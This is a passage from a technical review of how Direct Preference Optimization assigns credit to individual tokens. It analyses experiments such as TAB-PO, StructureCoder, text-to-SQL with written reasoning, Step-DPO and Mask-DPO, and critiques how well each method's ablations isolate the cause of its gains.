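| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 51.5% | 98.8% |
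| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was almost ten points better than the separate reward model on mathematics and code. It did worse mostly when the test responses resembled the training responses in meaning but used different words. In a small experiment with four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, the implicit reward ranked all the original phrasings correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. The separate reward model ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

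An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The analysis by Razin and colleagues explains how. Suppose two tokens $a$ and $b$ have the same meaning and compete at the same position, and only the network's output vectors can change. A small step that raises the log-probability of $a$ changes that of $b$ in proportion to

$$-\pi(a) - \pi(b) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

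If $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 0.3 and a third token has 0.4, this is −0.26. Rewarding one phrasing therefore lowers the probability of the other, and penalising a rejected phrasing raises the probability of its synonyms. A separate reward model avoids this because it scores the network's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

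The correction of a local error may therefore apply only to the exact words in the data. DPO might lower the probability of "1963" in the Everest answer but leave the probability of "the early sixties" unchanged, or even raise it. A display that covers only the original wording would not show this.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* explains the weaker ranking differently, arguing that DPO has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. It also reports that removing the log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, improves the implicit reward. This result also fits the account by Razin and colleagues, because the log-softmax makes synonyms compete. The argument about difficulty is less convincing, because Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them.

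### Lower reward, same mistake

The demonstration uses Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to prefer valid cycles over invalid ones. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model generated no valid cycles for any network in the training or test data.

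They also prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 148. A model that began by answering correctly once in a billion attempts could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still answer correctly less than once in six million attempts.

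Even for a single token, the reward doesn't show how likely the model is to write it, because it measures the relative change in the token's probability. With β = 0.1, a wrong digit whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 has a reward of −0.05. This may stand out against its neighbours, but the model still writes the digit more often than not. A token whose probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 has a far lower reward of −0.46, although the model almost never wrote it in the first place.

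A display can show where training changed the model's probabilities in a given text. For instance, it can show that a pair's margin comes mostly from wording and hardly at all from a wrong date. But the text is fixed, so each reward depends on preceding words that the model might not have written. To find out whether the model has stopped making an error, researchers have to sample many new answers and count how often the error appears. Neither Rafailov and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report such a count for the errors they display.

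## Experiments on tasks where a few tokens decide correctness

For some tasks, a program can count the errors that remain after training by checking, for example, whether an extracted record matches the correct one or a database query returns the right rows. In such tasks, one wrong token can make the whole output wrong. Researchers have tested alternatives to ordinary whole-response DPO in structured extraction, programming, database queries and mathematics. The alternatives usually score higher, but most of them also give the model extra information, so the higher scores don't prove that more precise credit assignment caused the improvement.

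### Wrong labels in structured records

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on PV-Miner, a dataset of messages between patients and healthcare providers. For each message, the model writes a list of records in JSON, a standard data format. Each record contains a code for the kind of communication, a more specific sub-code and the words in the message that support them. For example, the correct sub-code for a doctor's "Thank you for letting me know" is appreciation. A model might mistake it for a sign-off, but the rest of the JSON would be the same.

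The models first went through SFT on correct records. In each preference pair, the chosen response is the correct output and the rejected one is a copy with a small change, such as a swapped label, a missing record or an invented one. About 60% of the rejected outputs imitate mistakes that the SFT model made on held-out messages, and experts supplied the other 40% from cases that human annotators had found ambiguous.

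The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the model finds). The table shows the change in sub-code F1 after SFT, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.04 | +1.35 | −0.36 |
| DPO-Positive | +1.44 | +1.13 | +0.42 |
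| TDPO | +0.50 | −0.69 | −0.43 |
| TI-DPO | +0.88 | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| TAB-PO | +8.44 | +6.16 | +2.58 |

DPO helped little, and with Qwen2.5 7B it lowered sub-code F1 by 1.87 points. TDPO adds a KL constraint at every token, and TI-DPO estimates each token's importance from gradients. Neither did consistently better than DPO, so a token-level loss was not enough by itself. TAB-PO scored highest in every column, but its gain was smaller for larger models.

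The pattern was similar on SciERC, a dataset for extracting information from scientific text. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised the F1 score for linking mentions of the same thing by 0.40 points, and TAB-PO raised it by 6.00.

The settings in this comparison were probably poor for some of the baselines. IPO's sub-code F1 on PV-Miner fell from 74.5 to 6.3 with Llama 3.1 8B, but IPO nearly tied with DPO in the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues once they had tuned it.

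Fodeh and colleagues attribute DPO's weak results to what they call gradient dilution. On average, only 20.0% of the tokens in a correct PV-Miner output and 13.4% in a SciERC output directly affect the score. The rest are brackets, field names and other formatting. Tokens shared by the preferred and rejected outputs cancel if they come before the first difference, but shared tokens after it follow different text and can still take up part of the gradient. In plots of the gradient by token type, whole-response methods put a substantial share on formatting, while TAB-PO concentrated the gradient on the tokens that decide the score.

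These plots can't show that TAB-PO makes better use of the preference label. TAB-PO adds a second loss that acts mostly on the decisive tokens, which would raise their share of the gradient even if the DPO part stayed the same.

### Better credit or more imitation

The second loss, which the paper calls a barrier, is a selective form of SFT. In its normalised form, the TAB-PO loss for one pair is

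$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_t g_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_t)}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_t) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is a token of the chosen response, $s_t$ is the text before it and λ sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier acts only on chosen tokens to which the model gives a probability below the threshold τ. If there are none, it is zero.

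Unlike DPO's gradient, the barrier's doesn't shrink as the reward margin grows. Suppose the right sub-code has a probability of 0.3, β and λ are both 0.1, and the barrier covers five tokens. If the two responses first differ at the sub-code, DPO initially pushes the right sub-code's logit up with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.014 for the barrier. When the margin reaches 4, DPO's push has shrunk to 0.0018, while the barrier's is still 0.014 if the probability hasn't changed. The barrier also acts on uncertain tokens before the first difference, where DPO has no effect.

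TAB-PO therefore shows the model the right label again wherever the model is unsure of it. An ablation on Llama 3.2 3B indicates how much this matters:

| Training | Sub-code F1, PV-Miner | Relation F1, SciERC |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.64 | 38.65 |
| DPO | 70.68 | 39.56 |
| DPO with the barrier | 78.08 | 46.67 |
| The same, with extra weight on decisive tokens | 79.58 | 47.09 |

Most of the gain on PV-Miner came with the barrier, an imitation term, which accounts for a difference of 7.4 points. The token weights, which divide credit more finely, add 1.5. Fodeh and colleagues varied the barrier's strength and threshold but did not train a model with the barrier alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the preference pairs contribute once the barrier is present.

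The weak result of DPO-Positive supports this interpretation. Its penalty also protects the chosen response, but stops acting once the response's total probability returns to the reference level. The barrier keeps raising the probability of an uncertain label beyond that level. The models apparently needed to learn labels that SFT had not taught them well, so keeping what they already knew was not enough.

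In another ablation, near-identical pairs helped less than pairs with more differences. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, mean F1 rose by 1.2 points when the rejected outputs differed from the chosen ones by an average of 15.8% of the chosen tokens, but by only 0.2 points when the difference was 7.7%. A very small difference makes it clear what the label refers to, but a pair with more differences may cover more mistakes.

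TAB-PO also has more settings to tune than DPO. Fodeh and colleagues say they chose the threshold, the strength of the barrier and the mix of rejected outputs to counter each SFT model's main weakness on held-out data. Some of TAB-PO's lead may come from this tuning.

### A wrong block in a correct program

When DPO is trained on programs, it can penalise correct code that follows an error. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, show two 17-line programs that differ only in line 16, which calculates an area. The rejected program uses the wrong formula, and DPO lowers the probability of the last line after that formula, even though the last line is correct. Ren and colleagues argue that an earlier bug doesn't make the later code wrong, and that penalising this code means DPO needs more data.

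The objection is partly right, because DPO does penalise the line in the rejected program. But it also rewards the same line in the chosen program, and the two effects may largely cancel, so the size of the harm has to be measured.

Their method, StructureCoder, uses the ability of many code models to fill in a missing block when they see the code before and after it. In this format the later code becomes part of the prompt, so all the shared text comes before the first difference and cancels exactly. The pairs come from the 5,000 training problems in APPS, a programming benchmark that includes tests and reference solutions:

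1. A program parses a reference solution and removes one complete block, such as a loop or a function.
2. The model writes five versions of the missing block.
3. Tests on the reassembled program determine which versions work.
4. Each failing version becomes the rejected response, paired with the working version most similar to it.

About half of the training examples use the fill-in format. The rest use an ordinary chat format, in which the later code follows the block but does not count toward the loss. Training starts with short blocks and moves on to longer ones.

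Ren and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and compared StructureCoder with DPO applied to pairs of complete solutions. They also tested Focused-DPO, which selects complete solutions with long shared beginnings and endings. The table averages the eight scores they report, each the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.7 | 46.5 | 52.5 |
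| DPO | 41.7 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| Focused-DPO | 41.4 | 48.0 | 53.6 |
| StructureCoder | 43.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 |

StructureCoder scored about 1.5 points higher than DPO at every model size. DPO, which trains on whole solutions, still gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points. The ablations on the 1.5B model help explain StructureCoder's lead. LiveCodeBench is one of the harder tests in the set.

| Version | Average of eight scores | LiveCodeBench |
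|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole solutions | 41.7 | 7.8 |
| The same, trained on as many samples as StructureCoder | 36.9 | 4.1 |
| StructureCoder | 43.2 | 10.8 |
| Later code added to the loss | 42.8 | 8.2 |
| Earlier and later code added to the loss | 42.6 | 8.1 |
| Randomly chosen segments instead of complete blocks | 41.6 | 9.7 |

Putting the later code back into the loss lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 2.6 points, which supports the objection. The average score fell by only 0.4, about a quarter of the lead over DPO, and the score on HumanEval, an easier test, rose by 1.8. Adding the earlier code should make no difference because it cancels, yet it lowered the HumanEval score by 1.2 points. This suggests roughly how much scores vary randomly between runs, so the 0.4 drop in the average could be partly noise. However, the ablation probably understates the effect, since the later code also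 cancels in the half of the examples that use the fill-in format.

The average lead over DPO disappeared when segments were chosen at random, even though the loss still covered only the segment. Narrowing the loss therefore wasn't enough, and it also mattered that each segment was a complete unit of code.

The comparison with DPO also changes the training pairs, not just the loss. StructureCoder surrounds each block with a correct reference solution and gets several different pairs from one problem. Extra passes through DPO's original pairs did not make up for this, and left the 1.5B model worse than before preference training. More updates alone therefore can't explain the result, but a greater variety of pairs might.

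### Database queries with and without written reasoning

A text-to-SQL model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this task on Bird, a benchmark with large, realistic databases, where a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. They trained ten models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters in two ways. The direct version writes only the query, which averages 44 tokens, while the other writes its reasoning first, for an average response of 404 tokens.

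GPT-4o mini was given the correct query and wrote the reasoning for SFT. After SFT, each model answered the training questions several times, and Liu and colleagues paired a response whose query worked with one whose query didn't. They then trained both versions with ordinary DPO on whole responses.

With direct queries, DPO lowered accuracy in six of the ten models, and the average change was −0.2 points. With written reasoning, it raised accuracy in all ten, by 0.8 to 4.5 points and by 2.6 on average. These figures are for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When the models sampled their answers at random, DPO also raised accuracy with direct queries in all ten, by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

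If response length were the main obstacle to credit assignment, the direct version should have been easier to train, because its responses are about a ninth as long and a mistake makes up a larger part of each one.

For Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and colleagues sorted the SFT model's errors into 17 types and counted how many of each type DPO corrected. The table gives four of the types and the total.

| Error in the query | Corrected, direct | Corrected, with reasoning |
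|---|---|---|
| Wrong link between tables | 12 of 77 (16%) | 18 of 56 (32%) |
| Missing or duplicate values overlooked | 3 of 31 (10%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Text or number in the wrong format | 1 of 22 (5%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Invented database content | 14 of 59 (24%) | 28 of 102 (27%) |
| All 17 types | 86 of 643 (13%) | 145 of 634 (23%) |

DPO left 87% of the errors uncorrected in the direct version and 77% in the version with reasoning, even though every training pair contrasted a query that worked with one that didn't.

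DPO also introduced new errors. The direct version corrected 86 errors, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,534 test questions, so it must have made roughly 80 right answers wrong. The same subtraction gives a similar number for the version with reasoning. Reasoning helped mainly by correcting more errors and did little to prevent new ones.

As training continued, the direct model's average implicit reward for its own answers kept rising while its accuracy fell. The share of its queries that would not run grew from 2.0% after SFT to 19.6% after DPO, whereas in the version with reasoning it fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. In one of the direct model's failed queries, a wrong token that never appears in the training data received the highest reward, which suggests that probability had moved to outputs outside the preference pairs, as in likelihood displacement.

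Liu and colleagues tried other remedies on the direct version of Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy was 58.8% after SFT and 59.0% after DPO. Adding an SFT loss on the correct queries gave 60.0%. KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad one at a time, gave 59.8%. Halving or doubling β from 0.1 lowered accuracy below the SFT level, but made almost no difference in the version with written reasoning.

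The two versions differed in more than the format of the answer. SFT used 16 reasoned solutions but only one direct query for each question, and GPT-4o mini may have passed on some of its own knowledge. To test the second possibility, Liu and colleagues had weaker and stronger models write the reasoning and trained Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

| Writer of the reasoning | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO |
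|---|---|---|
| None (direct queries) | 58.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3% | 62.5% |

They conclude that written reasoning itself makes DPO effective. The final scores support a weaker claim. With reasoning from the 1.5B model, DPO gained 18.2 points, but most of that gain recovered what SFT on poor reasoning had lost, and the final score was no better than with direct queries. Better reasoning led to better final scores. Reasoning written by the 7B model, without help from a stronger model, gave a gain of 1.6 points over direct queries. Across all ten models, the versions trained on GPT-4o mini's reasoning finished an average of 2.9 points higher than those trained on direct queries.

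One possible reason is that a model writing a query directly has to choose how to link tables within a few tokens, before it has written down which tables are connected. Assigning credit to those tokens more precisely can't add that missing step. When the model reasons in writing first, it states its choice in words before the query, and training can change it there. The reduction in wrong links fits this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether DPO changed those words.

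### The first wrong step in a mathematical solution

In mathematics, models normally write out their reasoning already, so researchers have looked for ways to train on single steps. Lai and colleagues proposed Step-DPO for this in 2024. With $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps that both solutions share, and $s_k^w$ and $s_k^l$ for the correct and incorrect next steps, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

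According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), the motive for Step-DPO was that DPO penalises the correct early steps of a solution when it rejects the whole solution. This is a problem only when the two solutions' early steps differ, since shared steps cancel. When the early steps are shared, Step-DPO differs from DPO in practice by leaving out everything after step $k$.

Like Step-DPO, StructureCoder leaves out the text after an error, but it does so because code after a bug is often correct. Step-DPO can ignore the mathematical steps after a mistake because they usually build on it, and the model won't write them if it gets step $k$ right.

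The Step-DPO data contain about 10,000 pairs. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024) trained Qwen2 7B on the same pairs with ordinary DPO, and used Lai and colleagues' finished model as the Step-DPO version. Different teams trained the two models, so a difference between their scores could also come from the training settings.

Step-DPO trains on only one error per pair, and someone has to find that error. Full-Step-DPO addresses both limits by using a separate process reward model to give every step a reward automatically. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps Step-DPO as part of a longer training pipeline and labels the steps with another process reward model, Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd judges each step by sampling at least eight continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right final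 answer.

These labels avoid the cost of human annotation, but they depend on how well the model can finish the problem. Suppose a step is correct, but the model reaches the right answer from it only one time in ten. There is then a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail, in which case a rule that requires at least one success would mark the step as wrong. DPO would train the model to avoid a correct step, and the more precise loss would concentrate the whole penalty on that step.

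### Common ground and conflicts

In all four tasks, the alternative to ordinary DPO used information that the whole-response labels lack. TAB-PO repeats the correct labels, and StructureCoder places each block in a correct program. The text-to-SQL models learned from reasoning written with access to the correct query, and Step-DPO requires the location of the first error in a solution. No comparison keeps all of this information fixed and changes only how the loss divides credit among tokens. The closest ablations found smaller effects than the headline results: 1.5 points of sub-code F1 for weighting the decisive tokens, and 0.4 points on average for leaving later code out of the loss.

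The studies differ on how much imitation helps. TAB-PO's imitation term was associated with a gain of more than seven points over DPO, while adding an SFT loss to direct SQL queries gained about one point. The source of the imitated text may explain the difference. Fodeh and colleagues used correct labels that the model was unsure of, whereas Liu and colleagues used correct queries that the model had sampled itself and so could already write at least some of the time.

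They also differ on how similar the two responses in a pair should be. Ren and colleagues matched each failing block with the most similar working one, but Fodeh and colleagues saw smaller gains from the closest pairs they tried. Neither result settles the question, because Ren and colleagues did not test less similar matches and Fodeh and colleagues tested only one small model.

*Full-Step-DPO* describes DPO as less effective on long chains of reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues found that DPO worked reliably only when the model wrote out its reasoning. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because *Full-Step-DPO* compares two ways of training on reasoned solutions to maths problems, while Liu and colleagues compared SQL tasks with and without written reasoning. Writing out the steps may give the model a place to correct its mistake, but a label on the whole solution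 doesn't identify which step needs correcting.

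## Experiments on false statements in long answers and image descriptions

No program can reliably find every false statement in a biography or a description of a photograph, so people or other models have to mark them. Researchers can then use the marks to build better preference pairs, still with one label per pair, or to change the loss so that it treats the marked words differently. Trying both helps show whether DPO leaves local errors uncorrected because of its data or its loss.

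### Editing one disliked passage at a time

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The answers responded to demanding questions about documents such as news articles and Wikipedia pages. Annotators also ticked their reasons for each highlight, which included factual problems, such as false claims and misread sources, and stylistic ones, such as wordiness and an unsuitable tone. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

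The same Llama model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, with the annotator's reasons in its prompt. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 edits. Each edit provides a preference pair, with the version after the edit as the chosen response and the version before it as the rejected one.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on several kinds of pairs, and four people compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. A GPT-4 judge also rated answers to 138 prompts.

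| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human ratings, stepwise edits lead ordinary ranked pairs by 169 points, so people would prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. These ratings include only 263 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, equivalent to a preference rate of 51% to 81%. The GPT-4 judge gave a narrower interval of 207 to 291 points. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found a significant difference between stepwise edits and full rewrites.

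Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators needed 455 seconds to mark and rank two answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds they needed just to rank them. They had to read both answers closely in either case.

The gain doesn't seem to come from making the two responses as similar as possible. Full rewrites, which change several passages at once, did about as well as single edits. The first edits and the reduced sample of stepwise edits both consist of 277 single-edit pairs, but their scores from the GPT-4 judge differed by 167 points. First edits correct only the earliest disliked passage, while the reduced sample covers faults throughout the answers. A set of near-identical pairs may therefore need to cover many different faults to be useful.

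### Is the label or the loss to blame?

Every pair in this experiment had the usual one-bit label, and nothing in the loss marked the edited words. The models trained on edited pairs still did better than those trained on ranked pairs. This is evidence that the one-bit label alone does not explain the local errors DPO leaves uncorrected. A model can learn more from the same kind of label when the pair of texts is well chosen. However, the edited pairs also contained more information than the ranked ones, because the annotators' reasons had shaped the new text.

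The results also depended on the loss. For each kind of pair, CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses and kept the one that did best on validation data. This was ordinary DPO for the ranked pairs and APO-down, one of the losses intended for very similar responses, for the edited pairs. Training with DPO on the stepwise edits could degenerate catastrophically, and they point to likelihood displacement as one known way DPO can fail on such pairs. They give no Elo rating for DPO on edited pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 169-point lead depended on changing the loss.

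The models trained on edited pairs had also first been through SFT on the full rewrites, unlike the model trained on ranked pairs. SFT alone left the human rating almost unchanged, at 1377 against 1383, so it probably explains little of the gap by itself.

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DetailDPO, which trains on pairs of responses that differ in minimally altered details. On a test of regulatory documents, the detail error rate of Qwen2.5 7B was 0.28 before training, 0.19 after SFT, 0.15 after DPO on generic pairs and 0.11 after DetailDPO. DetailDPO's advantage over DPO on generic pairs was smaller for errors in scope and conditions, which usually span several tokens.

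### Rewards for single sentences

Before these DPO experiments, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained on marked errors in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used PPO, which can take a reward after each sentence instead of one at the end.

Their first experiment comes close to isolating credit assignment. GPT-2 Large continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an automatic classifier gave the continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after every sentence:

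$$r_j = \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$th sentence, so the reward is the fall in toxicity that the sentence causes. These rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel. The two versions therefore differ only in which sentence gets the credit.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. This is good evidence that more precise credit can help PPO even without a new judgement about the whole text. But the same classifier supplied the rewards and the test scores, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

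Wu and colleagues' second experiment used human feedback. T5-Large, a model with under a billion parameters, answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unverifiable claims, and noted missing information. The team trained a reward model for each type of fault and compared the result with RLHF on ordinary preferences. Marking faults and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

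The reward model for facts classified 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors after SFT, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% with the separate rewards. That reward model was also a training target and classified only 77.8% of sentences correctly, but the three systems ranked in the same order when people marked the errors. People judging overall quality preferred the model with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, with the rest tied.

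The ordinary preferences were part of the problem. A reward model trained on them predicted the annotators' choices with only 57.2% accuracy, while the reward model for missing information reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. Annotators also agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better. More precise feedback may therefore help because the judgements are more reliable, as well as because they identify the faulty words.

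### Corrected image descriptions

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to DPO. Its model, Muffin, describes images and answers questions about them, and it often mentions things that are not there. Human annotators corrected the false segments in about 1,400 of its responses, with an average of 2.65 corrections in 64 words. The corrected text served as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

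Yu and colleagues also changed the loss to give the corrected segments more weight. In place of the log-probability of the whole response, their version of DPO uses

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

where $C$ contains the tokens of the changed segments and $U$ all the others. They set γ to 5. In a 100-token description with ten changed tokens, this raises the changed tokens' share of the total weight from 10% to 36%.

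The table gives the percentage of responses in which human annotators found at least one false statement. VQAv2 is a set of short questions and answers about images.

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| SFT on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
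| Corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Yu and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence for the weighted loss, but the test had only 146 responses, so the difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three responses. The weighted loss gave six fewer responses with a wrong position and four more with a wrong number, and made no difference for objects. Dividing by $N$ also turns a sum into an average, which lowers the effective β, as in SimPO. If the ordinary version used the same β of 0.5 with a sum, the two versions differed in effective β as well as in their weights.

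Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs did much more, reducing the share of responses with a false object from 34.3% with SFT on VQAv2 alone to 21.9%. A loss based on whole responses can therefore remove many local errors when the pairs isolate them well.

How the annotators gave feedback also seems to have mattered. When trained on 200 corrected descriptions, the model had a similar rate of false statements to one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The texts came from different sources, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting instead of ranking.

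### Leaving sentences out of the loss

Corrections ensure that the chosen response has fewer errors than the rejected one. When a model samples both responses independently, the better one may still contain false sentences, and DPO reinforces them. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes such sentences from the loss.

They sampled several answers to each factual question from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect false statements, then marked each sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected one. Write $\ell(s)$ for the log-ratio of a sentence, $T_w$ for the true sentences of the chosen response and $F_l$ for the false sentences of the rejected one. The loss is then

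$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{s \in T_w} \ell(s) - \beta \sum_{s \in F_l} \ell(s)\right)\right]$$

The table compares the direct effect on the probability of each kind of sentence.

| Sentence | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| True, in the chosen response | raises it | raises it |
| False, in the chosen response | raises it | none |
| True, in the rejected response | lowers it | none |
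| False, in the rejected response | lowers it | lowers it |

Suppose the chosen answer about Everest gives the right height but dates the ascent to 1963, and the rejected answer gives the wrong height and the same wrong year. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of 1963 in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one, so the two effects largely cancel. Mask-DPO removes the increase but keeps the decrease, so the pair helps to correct the year. If the rejected answer doesn't mention the ascent, Mask-DPO no longer reinforces the wrong year, but the correction has to come from other pairs that have the false sentence in the rejected answer.

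The mask still applies to whole sentences, so when the rejected answer says that Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary made the first ascent in May 1963, training lowers the probability of both the wrong year and the correct names.

If the chosen and rejected responses open with the same true sentence, its two copies cancel in the ordinary DPO loss. Mask-DPO counts only the chosen copy, so training makes the sentence more probable. Some of Mask-DPO's benefit may therefore come from imitating true sentences, as in SFT, rather than from not rewarding false sentences or penalising true ones.

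Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2, but because it had also labelled the training pairs, they added FactScore, a separate method that splits an answer into small claims and checks each one. Each score is the percentage of sentences or claims that were correct.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
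| Before preference training | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Mask-DPO led DPO by 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 but by only 2.1 on the independent measure. On both measures, ordinary DPO accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. Mask-DPO still had an advantage in this test. With it, the model wrote more true sentences than with DPO (548 against 447) and fewer false ones (161 against 206).

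The source of the responses had a larger effect than the mask. When Gu and colleagues took the training responses from another model, InternLM2 7B, the ANAH-v2 score was only 59.4%. They also tried giving Llama a reference document while it wrote the chosen responses, which should have made them more accurate. The score fell to 39.4%, lower than before training, and the number of false sentences rose from 476 to 1,347. They suggest the cause was using different prompts for the chosen and rejected responses. Another possibility is that the model learned to give the kind of detail it had found in the documents, and invented it when it had no document.

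In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) use graded scores instead of a mask. GPT-4o scores every sentence, and the loss multiplies each sentence's log-ratio by its score. The version closest to ordinary DPO scores sentences only for helpfulness. Qwen2 7B trained with this version won 29.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, against 29.4% with DPO, and Llama 3 8B won 26.7%, against 25.9%. Both gaps are well within the 95% intervals, which extend about two points on either side.

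The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sentence scores, because Li and colleagues' method also selects the best sentences of the chosen response and the worst of the rejected one, and compares them in pairs. Even the full version, which adds scores for correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, produced answers that were only about as correct as those of the other methods.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements

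A model can improve its share of true statements by making fewer statements. Gu and colleagues also tested Mask-DPO on biographies, a kind of writing that was not in the training data. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of wrong facts in a biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

Gu and colleagues believe that training changed how the model's knowledge is organised. When they sampled up to 256 answers to each question and picked the most accurate, the trained model still scored higher, with 94.1% against 81.0%. However, the score is the share of sentences that are true, so a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful details would also do better. The shorter biographies make that explanation plausible.

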